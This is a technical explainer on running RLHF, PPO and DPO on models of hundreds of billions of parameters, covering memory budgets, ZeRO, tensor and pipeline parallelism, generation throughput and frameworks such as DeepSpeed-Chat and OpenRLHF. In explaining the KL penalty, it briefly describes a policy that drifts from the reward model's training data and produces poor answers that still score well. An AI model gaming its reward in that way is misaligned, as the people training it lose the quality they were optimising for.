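# Running RLHF and preference optimisation on models of hundreds of billions of parameters: parallelism, memory and throughput

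## What is trained, and how a large model is split across GPUs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to give answers people prefer. In pre-training, the first and longest phase, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. A model with only that training may continue a question instead of answering it. To address this, RLHF has people mark which of several answers to the same prompt are better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Preference optimisation is the broader term for training on such comparisons, and it includes methods that don't use reinforcement learning.

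The procedure is hard to run on a big model. Llama 3.1, the largest open model of mid-2024, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts), and by 2026 developers were running reinforcement learning on models above a trillion. A GPU, the processor that does this work, commonly had 80 GB of memory in 2024, far too little for one such model. Classic RLHF uses four models, one of which has to generate text inside the training loop. These demands may have influenced which alignment methods the developers of the largest open models chose. Judging whether they did requires calculating how much data must be held in memory and how much must be moved between GPUs.

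### Three stages and four models

Most later systems follow a recipe from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which OpenAI trained the model to imitate good answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts.

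Next came the reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It trains on pairs of answers with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better answer, $y_l$ the worse one, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score, $\phi$ its weights, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer's score pulls ahead. Nine ranked answers make 36 pairs, but Ouyang and colleagues put all the pairs from one prompt into the batch together, so the model had to process only nine texts.

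In the third stage, the SFT model answers 31,000 new prompts that have no human labels, the reward model scores the answers, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the SFT model's weights to raise the scores. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned this way to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which partly explains why the method spread despite its cost.

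The engineering trouble lies in PPO. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on NVIDIA's alignment toolkit, lists the four models PPO needs. In the table, a forward pass means running text through a model to get its output. A backward pass computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. A program called the optimiser then uses the gradients to change the weights.

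| Model | Starts as | Work in each iteration | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | SFT model | Writes answers, then trains on them | Yes |
| Reference model | SFT model | One forward pass, for token probabilities | No |
| Reward model | Result of the second stage | One forward pass, for the score | No |
| Critic | Reward model | One forward pass, for predicted scores, then trains | Yes |

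*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an RLHF framework from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, divides each iteration into generation, preparation and learning. The policy writes a batch of answers, the other three models process them, and then the policy and the critic are updated. Generation is slow because it takes a separate forward pass for every token, whereas preparation takes one pass per model for the whole text.

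### What the training optimises

The policy should score well without drifting far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy's answers to them. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. In practice the trainer subtracts $\beta\,(\log\pi_\theta(y|x)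 - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ from the score of each answer, which lowers the reward for an answer if the policy assigns it a much higher probability than the reference model does.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. If the policy moves too far from that data, it can produce poorly written answers that still score well. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty to each token. They also ran a variant that mixed in updates on pre-training text, because RLHF had lowered scores on some public benchmarks.

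PPO itself is older than its use on language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Its main objective, which the trainer maximises, is

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

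For a language model, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is everything before it, including the prompt. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$, the weights that generated the answer. $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the batch. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the outcome after that token was than the critic predicted. The "clip" function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$.

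The critic predicts the expected return $V(s_t)$ at each token. The trainer then computes $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. This measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the critic predicted. The advantage at position $t$ is a weighted sum of the $\delta$ values from $t$ onwards. The critic trains alongside the policy to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

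With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops adding to the objective once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided, so a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. The trainer can therefore take several steps on one batch of answers without ruining the policy, which is useful when generating answers takes a lot of compute. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. They measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. Their policies had only two layers of 64 units, so these scores are weak evidence about language models.

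The old policy $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is distinct from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The old policy changes at every iteration, and the trainer needs only the probabilities it gave to the tokens in the batch, which take little memory. The reference model is fixed for the whole run and has to process every new answer, so its weights must remain available.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes most of this machinery. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same penalised goal, whose exact solution for any reward $r$ is

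$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it is a sum over all possible answers. But the equation can run backwards: solved for the reward, it gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

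$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad u_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

This is the loss for one pair, and the trainer averages it over a stored set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The new symbol $u_\theta$ is the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities, without the $Z(x)$ term. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so $u_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and lowered that of the worse one by 3. Then $u_\theta$ is 0.2 for the better answer and −0.3 for the worse one, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.47. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the largest updates.

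DPO needs the policy and a frozen reference model, but no critic or separate reward model, and it generates no text during training. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, it matched or beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. That is far below 405 billion, and the derivation doesn't fully establish that the result holds at that size. It concerns the exact optimum, and a real run on a finite set of stored answers may produce a different policy.

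### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Training a model takes much more memory than storing its weights. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on memory in large-scale training, itemises the memory needed in the usual set-up, which uses Adam, the most common optimiser, and mixed precision, with most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for its 16-bit weight and 2 for its gradient. Adam adds a 32-bit copy of the weight (4 bytes), because small updates would be lost to rounding at 16 bits, and running averages of the gradient and its square (4 bytes each). The total is 16 bytes per parameter.

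GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion weights take 3 GB, needs at least 24 GB to train. A frozen model needs memory only for its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, as Sheng and colleagues point out for the reference and reward models. With hundreds of billions of parameters, even the weights are too large for one GPU. At 405 billion parameters they take 810 GB, slightly more than ten 80 GB GPUs can hold.

### Data parallelism and sharding

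The oldest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU (or group of GPUs) holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. At the end of the batch, an operation called an all-reduce averages the gradients across the copies and gives every GPU the result, so that all copies make the same update. For a model of $\Psi$ parameters, this moves about $2\Psi$ numbers through each GPU once per batch, which is modest traffic. The problem is memory, because each copy needs the full 16 bytes per parameter.

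ZeRO (zero redundancy optimizer), introduced by Rajbhandari and colleagues, keeps data parallelism but avoids duplicating the training state on every GPU. Each of its three stages splits more of that state across the $N$ GPUs. Their example is a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, which takes 120 GB per GPU under plain data parallelism.

Stage 1 shards the optimiser state. Each GPU keeps Adam's 12 bytes per parameter for only one sixty-fourth of the parameters, updates that slice, and sends the new weights to the other GPUs. This cuts memory per GPU to 31.4 GB. Stage 2 also shards the gradients, which cuts memory to 16.6 GB. Neither stage adds traffic, because each GPU now receives only the gradients for its own slice ($\Psi$ numbers) and the new weights (another $\Psi$), so the total stays at $2\Psi$. Stage 3 also shards the weights, which cuts memory to 1.9 GB. Each GPU must then fetch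 each layer's weights from the others just before using them, discard them, and fetch them again for the backward pass, so traffic rises by half, to $3\Psi$. FSDP (fully sharded data parallel), PyTorch's built-in version, works on the same principle as stage 3.

That 50% increase brings the traffic to $3\Psi$, which for 405 billion parameters in 16 bits is 2.4 TB through every GPU at every step, however little text that GPU has to process. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, measured the effect on speed for a 175-billion-parameter model and a fixed batch of 1,536 texts. On 384 GPUs, ZeRO stage 3 ran at 144 trillion operations per second per GPU, close to the 153 of their own mix of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. On 1,536 GPUs, ZeRO stage 3 ran at 44 and their mix at 141. They built the faster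 system themselves and didn't try ZeRO together with tensor parallelism, which might have narrowed the gap. ZeRO slowed down because, with more GPUs on the same batch, each had less computing to do for the same volume of weights. RLHF is exposed to this problem because its batches can be small. The PPO runs of Shen and colleagues used only 128 or 1,024 answers per batch.

### Tensor parallelism, and why it stays inside a node

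Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of similar layers. Each layer contains a block that multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $B$. Narayanan and colleagues describe how to split this block across two GPUs. Each GPU uses half the columns of $A$ to compute half of the intermediate result. The GPUs don't need to communicate during this step, because the non-linear function applies to each number separately. Each GPU then multiplies its half by the matching rows of $B$. Adding the two products gives the block's output, and only this addition needs an all-reduce. The other part of the layer, attention, is easy to split because it consists of many "heads" that work independently.

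Each GPU therefore stores a slice of every matrix and does part of every multiplication. This requires two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass, for every micro-batch (the portion of a batch that goes through the model at one time). The GPUs must wait for these exchanges because the next block needs the complete result.

Narayanan and colleagues give the traffic for each GPU as $8bsh\,\frac{t-1}{t}$ numbers per layer, where $b$ is the number of texts in the micro-batch, $s$ their length in tokens, $h$ the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and $t$ the number of GPUs sharing a layer. Their 530-billion-parameter model has a width of 20,480 and runs on texts of 2,048 tokens. Eight GPUs share each layer, and each GPU holds its part of three layers. Each text therefore causes about 1.8 GB of traffic per GPU.

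That volume calls for very fast links. A typical server, or node, holds eight GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, but links between nodes are much slower. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two nodes, each GPU ran at under 5 per cent of its peak speed. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) likewise advises keeping tensor parallelism within one node. Splitting layers too finely also produces small matrices, which leave a GPU's arithmetic units partly idle. Narayanan and colleagues recommend using tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a node, and other methods to scale further. All their models from 18 billion to a trillion parameters used eight-way tensor parallelism.

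### Pipeline parallelism and the bubble

The other way to split the model is usually pipeline parallelism. Each GPU, or each node of eight, holds a run of consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its output to the next. Only the activations (the intermediate results) at the boundary between stages are sent, once forward and once back per micro-batch. In the 530-billion example, that is 84 MB each way for one text, which ordinary links between nodes can carry.

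The weakness is waiting. Stage 2 can't start until stage 1 has produced something. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, a Google paper, reduced the waiting by cutting the batch into micro-batches, so that stage 1 can begin on the next piece while stage 2 handles the last one. With three stages and four micro-batches, the forward pass looks like this, each number being the micro-batch in progress:

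| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 | Slot 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | idle | idle |
| Stage 2 | idle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | idle |
| Stage 3 | idle | idle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In general, let there be $p$ stages and $m$ micro-batches, and let every stage need the same time for one micro-batch. The first micro-batch leaves the last stage after $p$ slots, and the other $m-1$ follow at one per slot, so the pass takes $m+p-1$ slots. Each stage works for $m$ of them and stands idle for $p-1$. The idle share, known as the pipeline bubble, is

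$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

which comes to 2/6, or a third, in the table. The backward pass runs through the stages in the opposite order. Its slots are longer, but the share is the same. With a single micro-batch the formula gives $1-1/p$, in line with *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024): one stage works and all the rest wait. Narayanan and colleagues write the bubble as $(p-1)/m$, which is the same idle time measured against the useful time instead of the total.

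Huang and colleagues call the bubble negligible once there are at least four times as many micro-batches as stages, which seems optimistic. For eight stages and 32 micro-batches, the formula gives a bubble of 18 per cent. Their Transformer test at that setting ran 6.3 times as fast as a pipeline with only one stage active at a time, while a perfect pipeline would have run eight times as fast. With few micro-batches, the formula overestimates the bubble. At eight stages and four micro-batches it predicts a speed-up of 2.9, but they measured 4.8, partly because stages can recompute some activations while they wait.

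Better schedules can reduce activation memory and shrink the bubble. GPipe runs all the forward passes first, so each stage must keep activations for all $m$ micro-batches. Narayanan and colleagues instead alternate one forward and one backward pass once the pipeline is full. The bubble stays the same size, but a stage never holds activations for more than $p$ micro-batches. They can also give each GPU several short runs of layers instead of one long one. With $v$ runs per GPU, the bubble time shrinks by a factor of $v$, but the traffic between stages grows by the same factor. In their tests, this could raise throughput by about 10 per cent.

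A small batch limits the number of micro-batches per pipeline, whatever the schedule. That number is $m = B/(d\,b)$, where $B$ is the batch size, $d$ the number of data-parallel copies and $b$ the micro-batch size. Pre-training batches contain thousands of texts, so $m$ can be large. For PPO on Llama 3.1 405B, Shen and colleagues used 21 pipeline stages, four copies of the policy and batches of 128 answers. Each pipeline therefore gets at most 32 micro-batches and, unless each GPU holds several separate runs of layers, is idle for at least 20/52, or 38 per cent, of its training time.

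The methods can be used together, and the total number of GPUs is then the number per layer times the number of stages times the number of copies. Narayanan and colleagues ran a trillion-parameter model with eight GPUs per layer, 64 stages and six copies, or 3,072 GPUs in all, and reached 52 per cent of the hardware's peak speed. The table compares the methods. Mixture-of-experts models add a fourth, expert parallelism, which places their sub-networks on different GPUs.

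| Form | Each GPU stores | It exchanges | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and optimiser state | Gradients, $2\Psi$ numbers | Once per batch |
| ZeRO stages 1 and 2 | All the weights, plus a slice of the optimiser state (stage 2: of the gradients too) | Gradients and new weights, $2\Psi$ | Once per batch |
| ZeRO stage 3, FSDP | A slice of everything | Weights and gradients, $3\Psi$ | Layer by layer, in both passes |
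| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Activations, $8bsh(t-1)/t$ per layer | Four times per layer and micro-batch |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some layers, complete | Boundary activations, $bsh$ each way | Twice per micro-batch |

### The memory sum for 405 billion parameters

One trained copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 405 billion × 16 bytes, or 6.5 TB. That fills 81 GPUs of 80 GB. For PPO with all four models at that size:

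| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 6.48 TB | 81 |
| Critic | 16 | 6.48 TB | 81 |
| Reference model | 2 | 0.81 TB | 10.1 |
| Reward model | 2 | 0.81 TB | 10.1 |
| Total | 36 | 14.58 TB | 182.3, so 183 |

The critic accounts for as much of this memory as the policy does, and the total depends more on its assumed size than on any other assumption. Ouyang and colleagues paired their 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and initialised the critic from the reward model. They chose the smaller size to save compute and because 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable in training. With a critic and a reward model of 6 billion parameters each, the total for a 405-billion-parameter policy drops to 7.4 TB, or 93 GPUs. The full total isn't hypothetical, though, because Shen and colleagues used a 405-billion-parameter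 critic in 2024.

Gradient precision has a smaller effect on memory. The figure of 16 bytes per trained parameter is for 16-bit gradients, but some training software keeps gradients in 32 bits because summing them over many micro-batches in 16 bits loses accuracy. This raises the figure to 18 bytes, and the four models then need 16.2 TB, or 203 GPUs.

The sum also leaves out activations, which a model being trained must keep from the forward pass until the backward pass. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that models built like GPT-2 produce about 12 numbers per layer, per token and per unit of width. By that estimate, a single text of 2,048 tokens produces 106 GB of activations in the 530-billion-parameter model. With recomputation, the GPUs keep only the input to each layer, here 8.8 GB, and run the layer forward again when the backward pass reaches it. This adds about a third to the computation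 and does not reduce the 14.6 TB of weights, gradients and optimiser state.

Offloading data to the CPU, meaning the server's ordinary memory, reduces the GPU memory needed. The frozen models are easy to offload because each is used only once per iteration. Shen and colleagues keep the reference model's weights in CPU memory and swap them with the policy's for that one pass, and they do the same with the reward model and the critic. Offloading both frozen models leaves 12.96 TB, which requires 162 GPUs. Moving the optimiser state of both trained models as well would leave only their 16-bit weights and gradients, 3.24 TB, which fit on 41 GPUs. But every update needs the optimiser state, and the link between CPU and GPU is slow. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work in which such transfers took up to half of the training time.

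These GPU counts are minimums because they assume that the software spreads every byte evenly and stores nothing twice. Without sharding, each additional data-parallel copy stores its own weights and gradients. Free memory can also be split into pieces too small to use. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw runs fail for lack of memory with over 30 per cent of it still free. The policy also needs memory while it generates text for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens and grows with the length of the text.

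## 2022–2023: The first RLHF systems and the cost of generating text

### Small critics and shared weights

Early developers made PPO fit in memory mainly by shrinking or merging the extra models. For OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic of that size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but it needed more compute, and its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a critic. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. At 16 bytes per trained parameter and 2 per frozen one, using the smaller reward model and critic cuts the memory for the largest run from 6.3 TB to about 3.3 TB.

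The open tools of the time cut memory use further. TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a Hugging Face library, merged the policy and the critic into one network. In *An Adaptive Placement and Parallelism Framework for Accelerating RLHF Training*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe the same arrangement in trlX, another open library, where the critic is just an extra layer on top of the policy. At 405 billion parameters, merging would save the 6.48 TB that a separate critic needs. TRL also offered low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them, so gradients and optimiser state take up almost no memory. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn that both methods can make the resulting model worse. A merged critic also can't start from the reward model's weights, as OpenAI's critic did.

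### Why generating text takes so long

None of this makes the policy generate text faster. To produce one token, the GPUs must read every weight from memory, and they use each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. They can't start on the next token until this one is finished. When few answers are being generated at once, the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for weights, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

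A 405-billion-parameter model has 810 GB of 16-bit weights, or 50.6 GB per GPU when split across 16 H100s, the GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Each H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 TB/s, so one pass over the weights takes at least 15 milliseconds. Generating an answer of 916 tokens requires one pass per token, which takes at least 14 seconds in total. The real time is longer because the GPUs sit in two nodes and must exchange results in every layer. Scoring the finished answer with a model of the same size needs the same amount of arithmetic but only one pass over the weights. This takes 47 milliseconds if each H100 runs at its peak of roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

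The remedy is to write many answers at once, since a single reading of the weights can serve all of them. For $n$ answers, a model of $\Psi$ parameters and $G$ GPUs, each with memory bandwidth $W$ and peak arithmetic speed $F$, one token per answer takes at least the larger of

$$t_{\mathrm{memory}} = \frac{2\Psi}{GW} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{\mathrm{arithmetic}} = \frac{2\Psi n}{GF}$$

The 2 on the left is bytes per weight, and the 2 on the right is operations per weight. The two times are equal when $n = F/W$, whatever the size of the model or the number of GPUs. For the H100 this is 990/3.35, or about 295 answers. Below that number, each additional answer adds almost no time, so 200 take hardly longer than one.

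RLHF runs often can't reach that point, sometimes because the batch is too small. OpenAI used 512 answers per iteration for InstructGPT, and if several copies of the policy share a batch of that size, each gets only part of it. The 2024 PPO run on Llama 3.1 405B used batches of 128 answers.

The KV cache is the other obstacle, because every answer in progress needs its own. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, give its size for OPT-13B, one of Meta's OPT family of open models. The model stores a key and a value for each token in each of its 40 layers. Each key or value is a list of 5,120 two-byte numbers, so a token takes $2 \times 5{,}120 \times 40 \times 2$ bytes, about 800 KB, and a text of 2,048 tokens takes 1.6 GB. For OPT-175B on eight 80 GB A100s (the H100's predecessor), they had 264 GB left for the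 cache, enough for 60,100 tokens. That is 29 full-length texts, but an A100 needs to process about 150 at once before arithmetic becomes the limit.

Llama 3.1 405B needs less cache memory per token because groups of its attention heads share keys and values. With 126 layers and 1,024 numbers for each key and each value, the same formula gives 0.52 MB per token. The 16 H100s have 470 GB free after loading the weights, so each of 295 answers could have 1.6 GB, or about 3,100 tokens including its prompt. However, the GPUs must also read the cache at every step. Each answer has its own cache, while one reading of the weights serves them all, so arithmetic becomes the limit only at a larger batch. With that larger batch, memory fills up before arithmetic becomes the limit once texts exceed about 2,000 tokens. The estimate also assumes that the GPUs hold only the policy's weights and the cache.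 In the early RLHF systems, the same GPUs also held the other three models and the optimiser state.

### DeepSpeed-Chat's hybrid engine

*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft's system for running all three stages of OpenAI's recipe. The system was built on ZeRO, whose stage 3 works well for training but poorly for generation, because the GPUs have to collect all the weights again for every token. With a 175-billion-parameter model, 350 GB of weights pass through every GPU for each token, or about 90 TB for a batch of 256-token answers.

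The hybrid engine avoids this by changing how the GPUs divide the policy's weights between the two kinds of work:

1. During training, the GPUs hold the policy in the ZeRO layout.
2. Before generation, the GPUs exchange their slices and regroup the weights for tensor parallelism. If the model fits on one GPU, no splitting is necessary.
3. DeepSpeed's inference software writes the answers, using GPU code tuned for reading memory quickly, while a memory manager looks after the KV cache.
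4. The engine gives the cache's memory back, returns to the ZeRO layout and trains on the scored answers.

The GPUs therefore collect the full weights once per batch of answers instead of once per token. The largest policy Yao and colleagues reported was OPT-175B. Their times and cloud costs for the PPO stage on 80 GB A100s were:

| Policy | GPUs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 8 | 9 hours | $290 |
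| OPT-66B | 8 | 2.1 days | $1,620 |
| OPT-66B | 64 | 7.5 hours | $1,920 |
| OPT-175B | 64 | 20 hours | $5,120 |

Supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training for OPT-66B took only another 87 minutes on the 64 GPUs, so PPO accounted for more than four-fifths of the whole. These were short runs. Each made one pass over 131,900 prompts of 256 tokens and wrote answers of 256 tokens. (Yao and colleagues put the total at 135 million tokens, which is twice what those numbers multiply to.)

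The runs also needed less GPU memory than four full-sized models would. The reward model for OPT-66B had 350 million parameters. Fully training a 66-billion-parameter policy takes 1,056 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, but a node of eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB, so the eight-GPU run must have used LoRA, which the system supports, or kept part of its training state in CPU memory.

Yao and colleagues calculated that generation was about 20 per cent of the arithmetic in the PPO stage, but it took most of the time in their breakdown of a run with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The hybrid engine helped most with generation, which they measured at up to 9 times the speed of Hugging Face's software and up to 15 times that of Colossal-AI, a rival training system. On one eight-GPU node, the whole PPO stage ran 1.4 to 10.5 times as fast as with Hugging Face's software and 6 to 19 times as fast as with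 Colossal-AI.

As Yao and colleagues added GPUs, throughput at first grew faster than the number of GPUs, because ZeRO left more memory free on each one for a larger batch. The gains flattened once the total batch reached the maximum of 1,024 answers per step. At 175 billion parameters, throughput per GPU fell because too little memory was left for a large batch.

### Paged memory and continuous batching

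Developers of software for serving chatbots were also working on this bottleneck. Kwon and colleagues found that actual tokens filled only 20 to 38 per cent of the memory that existing systems reserved for the KV cache. Those systems stored each text's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory and, because the answer's length was unknown in advance, reserved enough for the maximum length.

PagedAttention manages the cache much as an operating system manages memory. It divides the cache into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and records the location of each block in a table, so a text's blocks can be anywhere in memory. The system assigns a new block only when the last one is full, so the unused space for each text is always less than one block. Several answers to the same prompt can share the prompt's blocks, and the system copies a block only when one of the answers has to write to it. In tests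 with several answers per prompt, sharing saved 6 to 10 per cent of the cache with short texts and 16 to 31 per cent with longer ones. If memory still runs out, the system pauses the newest requests and either moves their caches to CPU memory or recomputes them later.

Kwon and colleagues built this into vLLM, an open-source inference engine (a program that only generates text), and combined it with continuous batching, an idea from an earlier system called Orca. In ordinary batching, once a short answer finishes, its place stays empty until the longest answer in the batch is done. With continuous batching, the engine removes any finished answers after every token and puts waiting prompts in their place.

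Looking blocks up in the table made the attention step 20 to 26 per cent slower, but larger batches more than made up for it. At the same delay per token, vLLM handled 2 to 4 times as many requests as the best earlier systems. Orca wasn't publicly available, so Kwon and colleagues compared vLLM with their own versions of it. On long conversations, vLLM handled 1.7 to 2.7 times the request rate of a version that was given every answer's length in advance. The advantage was smaller for OPT-175B on short texts, where even systems that wasted memory had enough for large batches.

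These tests imitated a public service, with requests arriving one after another. An RLHF run has all its prompts at the start and usually waits for the last answer before it trains. Continuous batching helps while prompts are still waiting, but once none are left, the batch shrinks and a few long answers can leave the GPUs running inefficiently. The gain in RLHF may therefore differ from the gain in serving.

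### A separate engine for generation

Hu and colleagues used vLLM to generate text in the training loop. When they profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B, generation took 80 per cent of the time. Their framework, OpenRLHF, puts the four models on different GPUs using Ray, a tool that assigns work to the machines of a cluster. vLLM generates the answers on its own GPUs. The other models process the answers, DeepSpeed trains the policy and the critic, and the policy's GPUs then send the new weights to vLLM over the network.

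For a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 A800s (a version of the A100 with slower links), Hu and colleagues used half the GPUs for vLLM, which ran four copies of the policy on four GPUs each. They split the other half evenly among the four models in the PPO loop. Four GPUs were enough to train the policy only because they kept Adam's data in CPU memory. The remaining 4 bytes per parameter take 280 GB of the 320 GB available. They compared this set-up with a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned and debugged themselves. The table gives seconds per 1,024 prompts.

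| Stage | 7B, DeepSpeed-Chat | 7B, OpenRLHF | 70B, DeepSpeed-Chat | 70B, OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 590 | 263 | 3,473 | 2,253 |
| Moving weights into place | 66 | 4 | 1,158 | 112 |
| Preparation (scores and probabilities) | 74 | 33 | 2,013 | 323 |
| Training | 126 | 171 | 3,763 | 1,801 |
| Total | 855 | 471 | 10,407 | 4,489 |

Across four model sizes, OpenRLHF was 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. Hu and colleagues credit both vLLM and the separate placement of the models, whose contributions vary with model size. At 7 billion parameters, almost all of the gain came from generation, and training was slower because fewer GPUs took part in it. At 70 billion, faster generation accounted for only about a fifth of the time saved. More came from training and preparation, where the separate models needed less splitting and less traffic to and from CPU memory. DeepSpeed-Chat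 had spent 11 per cent of each iteration moving the weights into place when its hybrid engine switched between layouts.

The stages in the table run one after another, so the 16 separate GPUs reserved for vLLM at 70 billion parameters were idle for about half of each iteration.

### Where to put the four models

Xiao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, dealt with idle GPUs by letting some of the work overlap. Their framework, FlexRLHF, offers three placements:

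| Placement | Where the models are | What runs at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Co-located | All four models share all the GPUs | Nothing: the models take turns |
| Interleaving | The reference model has half the GPUs and the reward model the other half; in a variant, the policy and the critic are separated too | The passes of the reference and reward models; in the variant, also the training of policy and critic |
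| Disaggregated | The policy and the critic train on one group of GPUs; extra copies of both, with the reference and reward models, work on another | Generation, preparation and training, on different micro-batches |

In the disaggregated placement, the extra copies only generate and predict, and they receive new weights after each round of training. The generating GPUs can therefore keep the weights in a layout that suits generation. The other models can also start on the first answers while the policy generates the rest.

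The experiments used Llama models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on up to 128 A100s, with all four models the same size, LoRA, and prompts and answers of 256 tokens each. The baseline was DeepSpeed-Chat, which co-locates the models. These are the results in answers per second:

| Model size | GPUs | Co-located | Interleaving | Disaggregated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32 | 61.95 | 69.44 | not tested |
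| 33B | 32 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 4.76 |
| 65B | 32 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.75 |
| 65B | 128 | 0.55 | not tested | 6.80 |

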